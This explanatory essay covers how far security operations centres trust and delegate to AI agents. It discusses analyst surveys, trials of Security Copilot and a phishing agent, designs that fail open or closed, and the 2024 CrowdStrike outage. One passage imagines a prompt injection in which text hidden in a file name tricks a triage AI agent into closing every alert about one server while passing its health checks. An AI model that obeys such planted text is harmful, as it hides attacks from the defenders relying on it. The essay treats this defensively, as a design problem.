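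Strike48, a security startup, asked security leaders what they would require before trusting an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction) to act autonomously. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 57% wanted proven accuracy in their own environment over time, and 53% wanted a full audit trail of the agent's actions and the data behind them. Smaller shares wanted technical enforcement of the agent's limits (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) and a reliable way to undo any action (40%).

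These answers fit different permissions, although the poll did not sort them that way. A summary needs little more than sources that the analyst can check, such as the screenshots that Banstola and colleagues' assistant attached. Before relying on recommendations, a SOC should know how often they are right on its own network, which it can learn by running the tool alongside its analysts and comparing their verdicts. An audit trail matters more once the AI acts, because someone may have to reconstruct why an analyst approved a mistake. Enforced limits and a way to undo actions become essential when nobody approves each action beforehand.

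Proven accuracy is the hardest of these to obtain. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A SOC could show that fewer than one in 1,000 of an agent's actions are wrong by reviewing 3,000 of them and finding no errors, which a busy centre might do within weeks. But it would need 30 real attacks, all detected, to show that the agent misses fewer than 10%. The Illinois supercomputing centre knew of 11 successful attacks in just over four years, so it would have waited more than a decade to see 30. A SOC can get an answer sooner by staging attacks, although an agent that catches these may still miss an unfamiliar one.

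### What analysts ask language models

The best record of the first permission in use comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. It classifies each query by its wording, its subject and the task behind it.

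Understanding or writing commands was the most common task, making up 31% of queries. Analysts typically pasted in a command found on a customer's machine and asked what it did. Another 22% of queries asked for help with writing, often with a request as brief as "make this better", and 11% concerned code. Exchanges were short, and three-quarters of the 532 conversations with more than one query had only two or three.

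Analysts' use of the model grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first months to more than 30 a day in early 2024, but it varied widely from one analyst to another. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, likewise said that the analysts preferred to get evidence and context for making their own decisions. But they had little choice. The model had no access to eSentire's systems and couldn't search the internet, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it lacked most of the evidence needed to judge whether an alert was real. The study therefore shows what analysts find useful in a text-only assistant, but not how much they would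 delegate to a tool that can search the logs itself.

The researchers also did not assess whether the model's answers were right. Errors at this stage can still affect the verdict, since an analyst who misunderstands a command may dismiss an attack. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and the model produced together were better and still saved effort.

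### What Microsoft measured

Microsoft employees have run most of the well-known trials of AI assistance in security work, and they tested Microsoft's own product, Security Copilot. Ndichu and colleagues class such results as vendor or preprint evidence, which they rank below peer-reviewed field studies.

Two early trials gave participants set tasks. The first, a laboratory experiment with security incidents, found that Copilot cut the time per task by 23%. The second, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), reported that administrators who used Copilot were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time. Their tasks were sign-in problems and device management, so the result is little evidence of how Copilot affects people's judgment of alerts.

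*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used data from working SOCs to compare 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. In the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. There was no significant difference in the first two months, and the third-month result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), so the true gain could be close to zero.

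Bono and colleagues also acknowledge that an organisation might have bought Copilot because its SOC had received a larger budget, and that the extra money alone could have sped up the work. The organisations that bought the tool were probably those that expected to gain most from it. The study measured how quickly analysts closed incidents, not whether they closed them correctly.

#### The phishing trial

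*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a later trial, did measure accuracy. In it, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and a brief reason. A third received the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

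The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono invented some errors to see whether analysts would notice. To make the agent appear to miss a malicious email, he reversed its verdict and attached a plausible reason for considering the email harmless. Each analyst's queue contained one such miss and one false alarm. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% reliable and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% reliable.

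The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. Those in the unaided group didn't know what that verdict was.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called an email malicious, the increase in analysts doing the same was not statistically significant. A verdict of "harmless" had a strong effect, whether it was right or wrong. It helped analysts clear harmless emails, but it also led them to overlook more of the planted attacks (46%, compared with 17% in the unaided group). This is a form of automation bias that practitioners already worry about. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, who said they had become less concerned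 about false positives and more concerned about missing attacks by relying too heavily on language models.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. About 83% of this gain came from skipping emails that the agent had judged harmless, and the other 17% came from its advice. In normal use the product closes the skipped emails itself, so most of the benefit came from letting the agent act within limits.

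Bono argues that people should not review the emails the agent closes, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway, but his own figures make this a closer decision. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious. If the agent finds 80% of the attacks and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, it would close 880 emails, including 24 attacks. Analysts who reviewed all 880 would catch about 13 of those attacks, since they noticed 54% of the planted ones, but would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails. The review is worthwhile if missing an attack is much worse than raising about nine false alarms and spending the time to read the emails, which might be true for a bank but not for a small firm.

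Microsoft's interest does not invalidate these trials, because analysts were randomly assigned to receive the agent's help and the company published a finding that reflects poorly on relying on its product. But Microsoft also chose the task and designed the errors, and nobody has shown that analysts respond the same way to mistakes the agent makes on its own.

### What the 2026 surveys count

Surveys give a broader picture of which permissions organisations have granted, but most of them come from companies that sell security products. Arctic Wolf, a security company, hired Sapio Research to conduct its survey, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports. Strike48 conducted its own poll. Dropzone AI and Prophet Security, which both sell AI that investigates alerts, also published surveys. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing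 AI in the SOC* covers Dropzone AI's survey, and IT-Online (2026) covers the one that the research firm ViB carried out for Prophet Security. Help Net Security names no sponsor for the SANS survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Limits or doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf | 1,350 decision-makers | 94% of organisations use language models | 53% trust AI with narrow actions, such as blocking an address |
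| SANS | 536 practitioners | 78% actively use AI in their security strategy | 63% report significant shortcomings |
| Strike48 | 534 leaders | 74% have deployed agents in the SOC | 30% allow high or full autonomy |
| Prophet Security | 250 professionals | 40% use AI in daily SOC work | 41% cite transparency as a barrier |
| Dropzone AI | Number not given by ITPro | 39% use AI in full production | 25% worry about wrong investigations or actions |

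The adoption figures range from 39% to 94% largely because the surveys asked about different things. A company whose marketing department uses a chatbot could count towards Arctic Wolf's 94%. An organisation trying out one agent might say it has "deployed" it, but not that it uses AI in full production. The respondents differ too. Strike48 asked leaders at organisations with at least 200 employees in Britain, Canada and the United States, and leaders may know more about what they have bought than about how analysts use it.

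Strike48's figure had been 36% in May. The share of SOCs with agents may have doubled within a few months, but a change in the sample or the wording could produce the same jump.

Strike48 found that the most common arrangement, used by 47% of teams, is for people to carry out the agents' actions or approve them in advance. Another 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% allow high or full autonomy. If these percentages refer only to teams with agents, about 22% of all respondents allow high or full autonomy. The survey doesn't show how carefully people consider the actions they approve.

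None of these surveys measured whether an AI tool was right, so they can show that people hold back but not whether their caution is justified. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that trust seems to rise as teams find more uses for agents. Experience might build trust, but teams that trusted agents from the start would also have found more uses for them.

### Earned distrust or costly caution

The simplest explanation for the gap between use and delegation is that the tools are not reliable enough to justify more delegation. In the SANS survey, use rose from about half to 78% in a year, and the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings also rose. They complained of false positives, difficulty with new threats, and confident but wrong answers. Nine per cent said that AI had misdirected them more than 20 times in the past year.

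Security practitioners also seem to distrust AI selectively. According to Bromiley of SANS, they are comfortable letting it classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Lee and See would call this functional specificity. One would expect it from people who have learned where a tool fails, and it is evidence against the idea that they simply dislike automation.

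The rival explanation is that caution does more harm than the tools would. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey said an investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that rate, 50 alerts a day would require about 63 hours of work, or eight analysts doing nothing else, and 74% of the organisations received more than 50. On average, the organisations surveyed left 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Dropzone AI puts the share at 55%, and Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says it is nearly half in many organisations. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert later became a material incident.

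These numbers are somewhat suspect because both vendors sell a remedy. The 60% is the share of organisations where this has happened, perhaps only once, so it doesn't measure how often ignored alerts matter. An analyst who had opened the alert might still have dismissed it, as Target's team did. But analysts are short of time, and a SOC without AI probably does leave many alerts unread, as the surveys report.

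The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different permissions. The doubts are strongest about letting AI confirm an attack or act on one. Investigating an alert requires only permission to read data and report on it. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that his company's agent works this way and cannot change anything in the customer's systems. A SOC can therefore have good reason not to let an agent disconnect machines, but little reason to leave half its alerts unread when an agent could investigate them.

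Read-only access still carries risk. The agent needs sensitive data, and 44% of Prophet's respondents named privacy as a barrier to wider use. The agent's verdicts can also mislead, as in the phishing trial. Wrongly calling an alert harmless changes little if nobody would have read it, but could turn a detected attack into a missed one if an analyst would have. A cautious SOC could therefore start by giving the agent the alerts that its analysts now ignore.

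This argument doesn't help with intrusions that spread in seconds. An organisation that won't let the machine act on those by itself should know whether its team can respond fast enough to justify that decision, which Target apparently did not know.

### Pressure and blame

Organisations also adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. In Arctic Wolf's survey, 51% said they now required AI features when evaluating vendors, but only 14% called AI central to their security operations strategy. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for SOCs. Sales figures are a poor measure of trust, since a manager may buy a product because competitors have it or because it comes with a tool the SOC already uses, and the analysts may then use it as little as they can.

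Fear of blame discourages security teams from automating their responses. If automatic malware deletion had stopped Target's tills in the weeks before Christmas, the failure would have been obvious, and the person who switched it on would have had to explain why. Leaving it off risked a less likely but much larger failure, for which responsibility would be harder to assign. A security chief might therefore choose the setting that better protects their career, even if it is worse for the company. Respondents to Arctic Wolf's survey cited uncertainty about who is accountable as one reason they were slow to adopt AI agents.

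An audit trail helps establish what happened, but managers must still decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. If they hold the analyst responsible for every action, the analyst has good reason to check each one, which uses up much of the time the agent saved. If they hold nobody responsible, approval is likely to become a formality. One workable division is to make managers responsible for the limits they set on the agent and analysts responsible for the cases they review.

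Candon also told ITPro that talk of AI agents makes security leaders nervous, especially after recent high-profile incidents involving such agents.

### Junior analysts

Many analysts learn the job by doing triage, the work that AI agents most often take over. Most leaders in Strike48's survey said they were adapting junior roles, with 42% retraining first-level analysts to supervise agents, 38% moving them into investigation, and 30% adding entry-level staff. In Prophet's survey, 57% expected AI to reshape SOC jobs over the next two years without reducing headcount.

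Those are managers' plans, but some analysts report a different experience. In a September survey by the security company Swimlane, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, 24% of SOC analysts said AI had limited their ability to build skills. One in ten expected fewer opportunities for junior analysts to gain experience.

Beginners who are asked to supervise agents may never get to practise the skills they need, a problem Bainbridge warned about. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied was more careful and gave its assistant only to experienced analysts. In the phishing trial, analysts with no more than a year's experience found a larger share of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. If so, an agent that closes most of those emails would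 remove the practice that made them good at spotting malicious ones.

Language models may replace some of that training. At eSentire, more than half of the participants were first-level analysts, and some of the longer conversations were lessons on subjects such as authentication. But analysts learn less about judging alerts by asking what a command does than by reaching a verdict and later finding out whether it was right. A SOC could keep a sample of routine alerts for trainees to judge before they see the agent's answer. A senior analyst would investigate any disagreements, which would train the junior analysts and give the SOC some of the evidence it needs about the agent.

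## Choosing what a system does when it fails

An AI agent that closes harmless alerts can stop working if its server crashes or it loses access to the logs. The SOC then needs another way to deal with those alerts. It could treat them as harmless, hold them all for an analyst or fall back on a simpler tool. If nobody chooses in advance, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to write the error handling.

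Schneier argued for planning for failure in *Beyond Fear* (2003, quoted in Verhoeff 2004). He wrote that safety engineers design for random faults, but security engineers also face an adversary who causes faults when and how they most help the attack. *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a magazine profile of Schneier, reports his view that how well a security measure fails matters more than how well it works.

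The profile's example is Seattle's airport, where someone ran through a metal detector and disappeared onto the train between terminals. The authorities quickly identified the runner, who worked at a concession stand, but still emptied every terminal and screened everyone again, including passengers who had already boarded. The airport had detected the breach but had no way to contain it. Schneier suggested a button near the X-ray machines that would stop the train.

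His view goes too far if taken literally, because a measure that stops nobody isn't worth having, however gently it fails. But almost all of the airport's losses that day came from its response.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

In Schneier's terms, a system fails passively when it should act but does not, and actively when it acts but should not. *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier*, a review of his book, notes that specialists usually speak of false negatives and false positives, and raises the question of whether the two pairs of terms match exactly. They don't quite match, because a system can classify correctly and still fail. A siren with a flat battery fails passively even if its detector correctly classified the intruder, and a jammed lock fails actively when it keeps out an employee whose badge it has accepted.

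According to Schneier, active failures are more frequent in most security systems because a security measure affects ordinary users all the time and attackers only occasionally. *Review of Beyond Fear* repeats his example of face recognition at a football stadium. A system that was 99.9% effective would wrongly flag 75 people at each game and correctly identify a terrorist once every 133 games, or about 10,000 false matches for each real one.

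He concluded that systems with many active failures are "almost always more trouble than they're worth". Whether that is true depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. The detector in the earlier example of 1,000,000 daily events raised about 10,000 false alarms a day, caught 19.8 attacks and missed 0.2. Its false alarms do more harm than its misses unless a missed attack is at least 50,000 times as bad as a false alarm. But the detector is worth having if a missed attack is more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, because it raises about 500 false alarms for each attack it catches.

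If each false alarm costs $5 in analyst time, the detector pays for itself when each attack it stops saves about $2,500, provided that analysts check every alarm. If the detector instead blocks customers automatically, and each wrongly blocked customer costs $50, each stopped attack has to save about $25,000. The same error rates can therefore be tolerable in a system that alerts a person but too high in one that acts on its own.

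### Safe doors and secure doors

When a check stops working, a system that fails open lets everything through, and one that fails closed blocks everything. A system is fail-safe if its failure leaves people unharmed, and fail-secure if its failure leaves what it guards protected. *SC-24 Fail In Known State*, a US government security control in the version on STIG Viewer, similarly distinguishes a "known safe state", which prevents injury, from a "known secure state", which protects information.

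Door fitters use "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" more narrowly. iDigHardware's *Decoded 4* (2015), a guide to electrified locks, describes a fail-safe lock as one whose outside handle unlocks when the power fails, and a fail-secure lock as one whose outside handle stays locked. A fire door has to serve several purposes during a power cut.

| Aim | What the door should do |
|---|---|
| Let people escape | Open from the inside |
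| Hold back fire and smoke | Stay latched shut |
| Keep intruders out | Stay locked from the outside |
| Let people back in from a smoky stairwell | Unlock from the outside |

An exit door can be locked against people outside and still let people inside escape. US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) forbid any device on an exit door that could restrict its emergency use if the device fails, but they allow a bar that locks only from the outside.

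The danger arises when the way out depends on the electronics. Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System* describes a building whose fail-secure locks had no connection to the fire alarm, so occupants could not have got out in a fire. Reading notes on Schneier's book, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, recount a much older case, the 1903 fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago. The theatre had no sprinklers and advertised itself as fireproof because a curtain would seal off the stage. During the fire, the curtain caught on a stage light. The exits were locked or had an unfamiliar lever, and about 600 people died.

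A door can also hold back fire without trapping people. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012) explains that an electric strike, the part of the door frame that grips the latch, must be fail-secure on a fire door so that the door stays latched. People inside can still leave because their handle pulls back the latch whether or not the strike is locked.

The last two aims in the table conflict, because an intruder and someone fleeing a smoky stairwell are on the same side of the door. If the door unlocks whenever the power fails, anyone who can cut the power can walk in. A designer can reduce the danger by making the fire alarm release the lock, but an intruder can then set off the alarm. The review of *Beyond Fear* complained that Schneier did not stress enough how often fail-safe and fail-secure conflict. The criticism is fair, because somebody has to decide which aim comes first,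 and a general instruction to fail well does not settle that.

### Refusing by default

Computer scientists have long preferred to refuse access when in doubt. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this principle "fail-safe defaults". A program or user has no access to anything unless a rule grants it. The equivalent term for door locks is "fail-secure".

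Denying access unless a rule permits it has two advantages. Designers of a large system will overlook some of the things in it, and whatever they overlook stays protected. Mistakes are also easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to admit someone who should have been refused and has no reason to report it.

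Programmers still write software that fails open. In April 2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed a flaw in fast-jwt, a software library that checks the signed tokens that keep people logged in to websites. The standard requires software to reject a token if it doesn't understand an extension marked as critical, but fast-jwt accepted such tokens. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue entry for failing open, this weakness typically arises because designers want to reduce support costs by keeping a product working, and it gives administrators a false sense of security.

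Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The argument for refusing access is weaker when the check itself breaks, and in a hospital a refusal may be unsafe. A missing permission inconveniences one user, who can ask for it, but a broken check that fails closed stops everyone at once. Outages at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 showed how much such failures in security software can cost.

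### What each choice costs

Suppose a filter that inspects requests to a company's website stops working. Let *h* be the probability that an uninspected request is harmful. Passing a harmful request costs *C*<sub>pass</sub>, and blocking a legitimate one costs *C*<sub>block</sub>. As with the earlier threshold for responding to an alarm, failing closed is cheaper when its average cost, (1 − *h*)*C*<sub>block</sub>, is less than the *hC*<sub>pass</sub> of letting requests through, which is when

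*h* > *C*<sub>block</sub> / (*C*<sub>block</sub> + *C*<sub>pass</sub>)

Here, *h* applies to all the traffic, because without the filter nobody can tell which requests are harmful. If wrongly blocking a request causes a loss of 1 and wrongly passing one causes a loss of 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The table applies these losses to 10,000 requests.

| Harmful share | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
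|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 500 | 9,999 |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 9,980 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 9,900 |

Because attacks are rare, the rule often favours failing open. This conflicts with blanket rules such as one on ATO Pathways, which requires a device that detects and blocks intrusions to fail closed. That requirement makes sense on a network where a successful attack would be catastrophic. If passing a harmful request did 100,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, the threshold for failing closed would fall to 0.001%.

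The notes on Schneier's book give a shop that accepts a credit card it can't verify as an example of brittle security. The shop may be acting sensibly. On a $100 sale with a $30 profit, turning away an honest customer costs $30, and accepting a stolen card costs the $70 the shop paid for the goods. The shop should therefore accept unverified cards unless more than 30% of them are stolen.

The rule can mislead because it treats each request separately. An intruder may need only one request to get in, so a hundred harmful requests might do little more damage than the first. The harm from blocking requests also grows with the length of the delay. Holding email for ten minutes does almost no harm, but holding it for a week could stop a business. A mail filter might therefore fail closed at first and let an administrator decide what to do if the fault lasts longer than an hour.

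### When an attacker can cause the failure

The calculation also assumes that traffic during a failure is much like traffic at other times. An attacker who can break the filter will do so just before attacking. Suppose 0.01% of requests are harmful during an accidental failure and 5% during a deliberate one. If a share *q* of failures is deliberate, then

*h* = 5% × *q* + 0.01% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds the 0.2% threshold when *q* is more than about 3.8%, so the company should fail closed if it expects more than about one failure in 26 to be deliberate. A history of purely accidental failures is only mildly reassuring, because attackers gain a reason to break the filter once they learn that it fails open. Similarly, the shop's policy of accepting unverified cards would be much worse if thieves started cutting its telephone line.

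MITRE gives the example of a network switch, which keeps a table of addresses so that it can send each message only to the right machine. An attacker can flood the switch with false addresses until the table overflows, and some switches then send every message to every machine, including the attacker's. MITRE suggests limiting how many addresses the switch records for each connection, so that a flood on one leaves the others working normally.

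Attackers can also exploit a system that fails closed. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing authorised use as a form of sabotage, and someone who wants to shut down a company's website only needs to break a filter that fails closed. The company therefore has to judge whether its likely attackers want to get in or to disrupt it. It may do better to spend money on making the filter harder to break, which helps against both.

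An attacker can also persuade operators to switch off a working system by triggering false alarms. According to the notes on *Beyond Fear*, rebels in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan repeatedly set off the sensors at a Soviet base by throwing a rabbit over the fence at night, until the soldiers switched the sensors off and left the base open to attack. In Washington, American spies fired sugar pellets at the windows of the Soviet embassy during thunderstorms, with the same result. These are anecdotes from a popular book, but the fishermen on the *Louisa* switched off their flood alarms for much the same reason. A system designed to fail closed can still fail open if its operators can silence it indefinitely. Designers could make an "off" setting expire after an hour and display it prominently until then.

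### Reduced modes

Most systems can keep working partially when they can't work fully. *Homeland Insecurity* describes good security systems as "ductile", an engineering term for materials that stretch before they break, and bad ones as brittle. Engineers call planning for partial operation "graceful degradation". The designer lists several reduced modes in order, each less useful but less demanding than the one before, and specifies when to enter each mode and what the operators should do.

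The table shows an invented case in which an AI triage service receives 1,000 alerts a day. The nine analysts in the earlier deferral example can review 432 of them.

| Mode | When to use it | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | The AI agent passes its regular tests | Review the 150 alerts that the agent passes on |
| Simpler rules | The agent fails or gives no answer | Review the 432 most severe of the 600 alerts left after fixed rules remove known benign triggers |
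| Unsorted queue | The rules fail too | Review 432 of the 1,000 alerts, chosen at random |
| Manual watch | No alerts arrive | Search the logs of the most important servers |

Even the unsorted queue offers some protection. An analyst would have a 43% chance of seeing any given alert, and about an 82% chance of seeing at least one if an attack raised three. Working through the queue in order of arrival would be worse, because new alerts would wait behind a growing backlog.

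The service should also have fewer permissions when there is less evidence that it works. If the agent can disconnect laptops in full service, it should lose that permission when it fails its tests. Alerts it has not judged should stay open, because closing them automatically would amount to failing open.

The reduced modes help only if they keep working during the fault that triggers them. If the fixed rules run on the same server as the AI agent, a power cut stops both. This kind of common-cause failure also weakens confirmation by a second sensor. The service also needs a stricter condition for returning to a mode than for leaving it, such as an hour of passed tests. Otherwise, it may switch back and forth, and analysts may lose track of what it is doing.

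Operators have to know which mode the system is in. The US control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* includes alerting them to a failure and giving them specific instructions, which may be to restart the system, call a named person or do nothing. Operators also need practice. Schneier wrote that "any system that is rarely used will fail when used". A SOC could run without its AI agent for a few hours each month to test the fixed rules and preserve some of the analysts' skill at triage.

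### Failures that nobody notices

None of these modes helps if nobody knows the system has failed. Suppose an organisation suffers three intrusions a year and its detector stops working. If staff notice at once and repair it in two hours, the chance of an intrusion in that time is less than one in 1,000. If nobody notices for 60 days, the organisation can expect about half an intrusion to go undetected, while its analysts take the lack of alerts as a sign of safety. The Tornado's crew were in this position in 2003, because their transponder had failed without any warning in the cockpit.

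When a busy detector stops working, staff can notice the silence. The Illinois supercomputing centre had about ten alerts a minute left after automatic handling, so a silent half-hour would have looked strange. But a detector that raises an average of one alert a month, at random times, has about a 5% chance of staying silent for three months even if it is working perfectly. Reducing false alarms therefore also means that staff take longer to notice when the detector has stopped.

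#### Heartbeats

A common remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the detector sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate monitor raises an alarm when heartbeats stop. The monitor turns a passive failure into an active one, which people are much more likely to notice.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. If the detector sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses 1% of them at random, a monitor that raises an alarm after one missing heartbeat would raise about 14 false alarms a day. If it waited for three missing heartbeats in a row, it would raise about one false alarm every two years and still report a real failure within about four minutes. Network faults tend to come in bursts, so the real rate would be higher. The monitor should also run on different equipment from the detector, and a person or a second monitor should check that it works.

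NORAD's filler messages in 1980 were a kind of heartbeat, and they led to false alarms. A heartbeat should therefore have a format that no single fault can turn into an alert.

#### Test alerts

A heartbeat shows that a program is running and that its messages get through. The program might still have lost its feed from the sensors or be using an empty list of rules. To detect these faults, engineers can create a harmless event that should raise an alert, such as a test file the detector should flag as malicious, and check that the alert appears on an analyst's screen. If the test runs once a day, it will reveal a complete failure, on average, 12 hours after it occurs.

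The test event should take the same path as a real one, since a shortcut would leave part of the system untested. But an analyst needs a quick way to identify it as a test, such as a list of scheduled tests on a separate system. The simulated attack that reached NORAD officers' screens in 1979 had no label identifying it as a test. A passed test covers only one kind of event, so a detector that detects the test file may still have lost the rule for a different attack. Engineers can rotate the tests among rules, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

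A system that fails open particularly needs these tests, because everything may seem to work better than usual when a check fails. If a check fails closed, the people it blocks will report the problem within minutes.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A list of reduced modes covers only the failures that its designers thought of. David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's capacity to stretch beyond what its designers planned. He thinks every system eventually meets events outside its limits, so he asks how much spare capacity its people have to adapt and how close they are to using it up.

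The notes on *Beyond Fear* similarly distinguish static from dynamic security. Automated systems usually respond in one fixed way, which works best against attackers who copy earlier attacks. Defending against an inventive attacker requires responses that can change. Schneier added that people are usually responsible when a security system withstands a new kind of attack.

The list may not cover every way the triage service can fail. Suppose an intruder hides text in a file name that tricks the AI agent into closing every alert about one server. The heartbeat continues and the agent passes its daily test, so the service stays in full mode. An analyst with time to look through closed alerts might notice that the agent always closes this server's alerts. Once the SOC knows about the trick, engineers can add a test for it, but the next attacker may use a different trick.

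The two approaches lead to different spending. A manager who wants graceful degradation pays engineers to list possible failures, then build and rehearse fallbacks. A manager who follows Woods keeps some of the analysts' time free, trains them in each other's jobs and gives them access to raw data. This manager also lets them depart from the plan and arranges to borrow staff from other teams. In the earlier queue example, an analyst who was busy 95% of the time had almost no capacity for a surprise and took an average of 200 minutes to decide a case.

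Graceful degradation is easier to justify than spare capacity because engineers can switch off a component and see whether the fallback works. Spare capacity looks wasteful when nothing is going wrong. Nobody can test a team against every surprise, but managers can hold unannounced exercises and measure how long the team takes to find extra help. It seems sensible to plan reduced operating modes for failures that are common or easy to foresee, and to keep people in reserve for the rest.

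Detailed plans and improvisation can undermine each other. A detailed plan can stop people from using what they know, as in June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's instructions required its controller to send crews to their aircraft although NORAD had no sign of a launch. Improvisation can defeat a safe design, as when someone props open a fire door because the lock keeps sticking. A good plan therefore lists the few defaults that nobody on duty may override, such as always letting people leave the building, and specifies who may change the others.

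## Limiting and reversing the damage of a failure

Even a well-chosen default can do great harm if it takes effect everywhere at once. A filter that fails closed on one server turns away a few visitors, but the same fault on every server takes the company offline. Designers can limit in advance how far an error spreads and prepare a way to undo it.

### Ways to keep a failure small

The table lists the main measures. Each one costs some speed or protection.

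| Measure | Failure it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate compartments | An intruder or a fault spreads from one part of a system to the rest | Duplicate equipment, and slower work across the boundaries |
| Least privilege | A mistaken or hijacked program uses access it never needed | Delay when someone needs more access in an emergency |
| Read-only access | A wrong conclusion changes a working system | A person has to carry out every response |
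| Cap on machines per action | One wrong decision repeats across the organisation | Slower response to an attack that really is on many machines |
| Staged release | A faulty update reaches everyone before anyone notices | Later protection for machines at the end of the queue |
| Rollback | A faulty change stays in place | Loss of whatever protection the change added |
| Rehearsed manual fallback | The tools that staff need for repairs fail as well | Time for drills, and backup access that an intruder might steal |

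Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving each program and user only the access their job requires. Read-only access, which the university SOC gave its AI assistant, is a strict form of it.

These measures protect only against failures that can't cross the boundaries between parts of a system. A hospital might divide its network so that malware in the billing office can't reach the wards. But if the computers in both places install the same faulty security update at the same time, the division won't limit the damage.

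### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to detect and block attacks. New sensor code goes first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also updates the sensor with "Rapid Response Content", files that specify which behaviour the existing code should look for. In July 2024 it released these files to all customers at once, to protect them quickly against new attacks.

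#### How the file passed validation

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new kind of detection rule in a sensor version released that February. The rule's definition listed 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the rules in the tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The first rules customers received also had a wildcard there and worked.

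On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator approved that rule because the definition specified 21 values. The sensor's list had only 20, so when the sensor looked up the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company released the file: a successful stress test in March, several earlier rules that had caused no trouble, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The stress test and the earlier rules involved other files and could not have exposed the fault, since none of them used the 21st field. The validator relied on the same mistaken definition that engineers used to write the rules, so its approval was not independent evidence for technical trust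 in the file.

#### Why the machines could not restart

The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that many security vendors choose this arrangement because kernel code can observe the whole system, start before most malware and resist attempts to switch it off. But if kernel code fails, Windows can't restart it as it would an ordinary application, and the whole machine stops.

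CrowdStrike's sensor starts early when a computer boots and keeps its rule files on the disk, so an affected machine tended to load the faulty file and crash again each time it restarted. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that came online later, but it couldn't repair those already crashing.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* reports that staff had to restart each affected device in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file by hand. If a company had 10,000 such machines and each took 15 minutes, 50 technicians would need 50 hours, or more than six working days.

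Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The outage did so much damage because many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. CIO Dive reports that it paralysed airlines, banks and hospitals and cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

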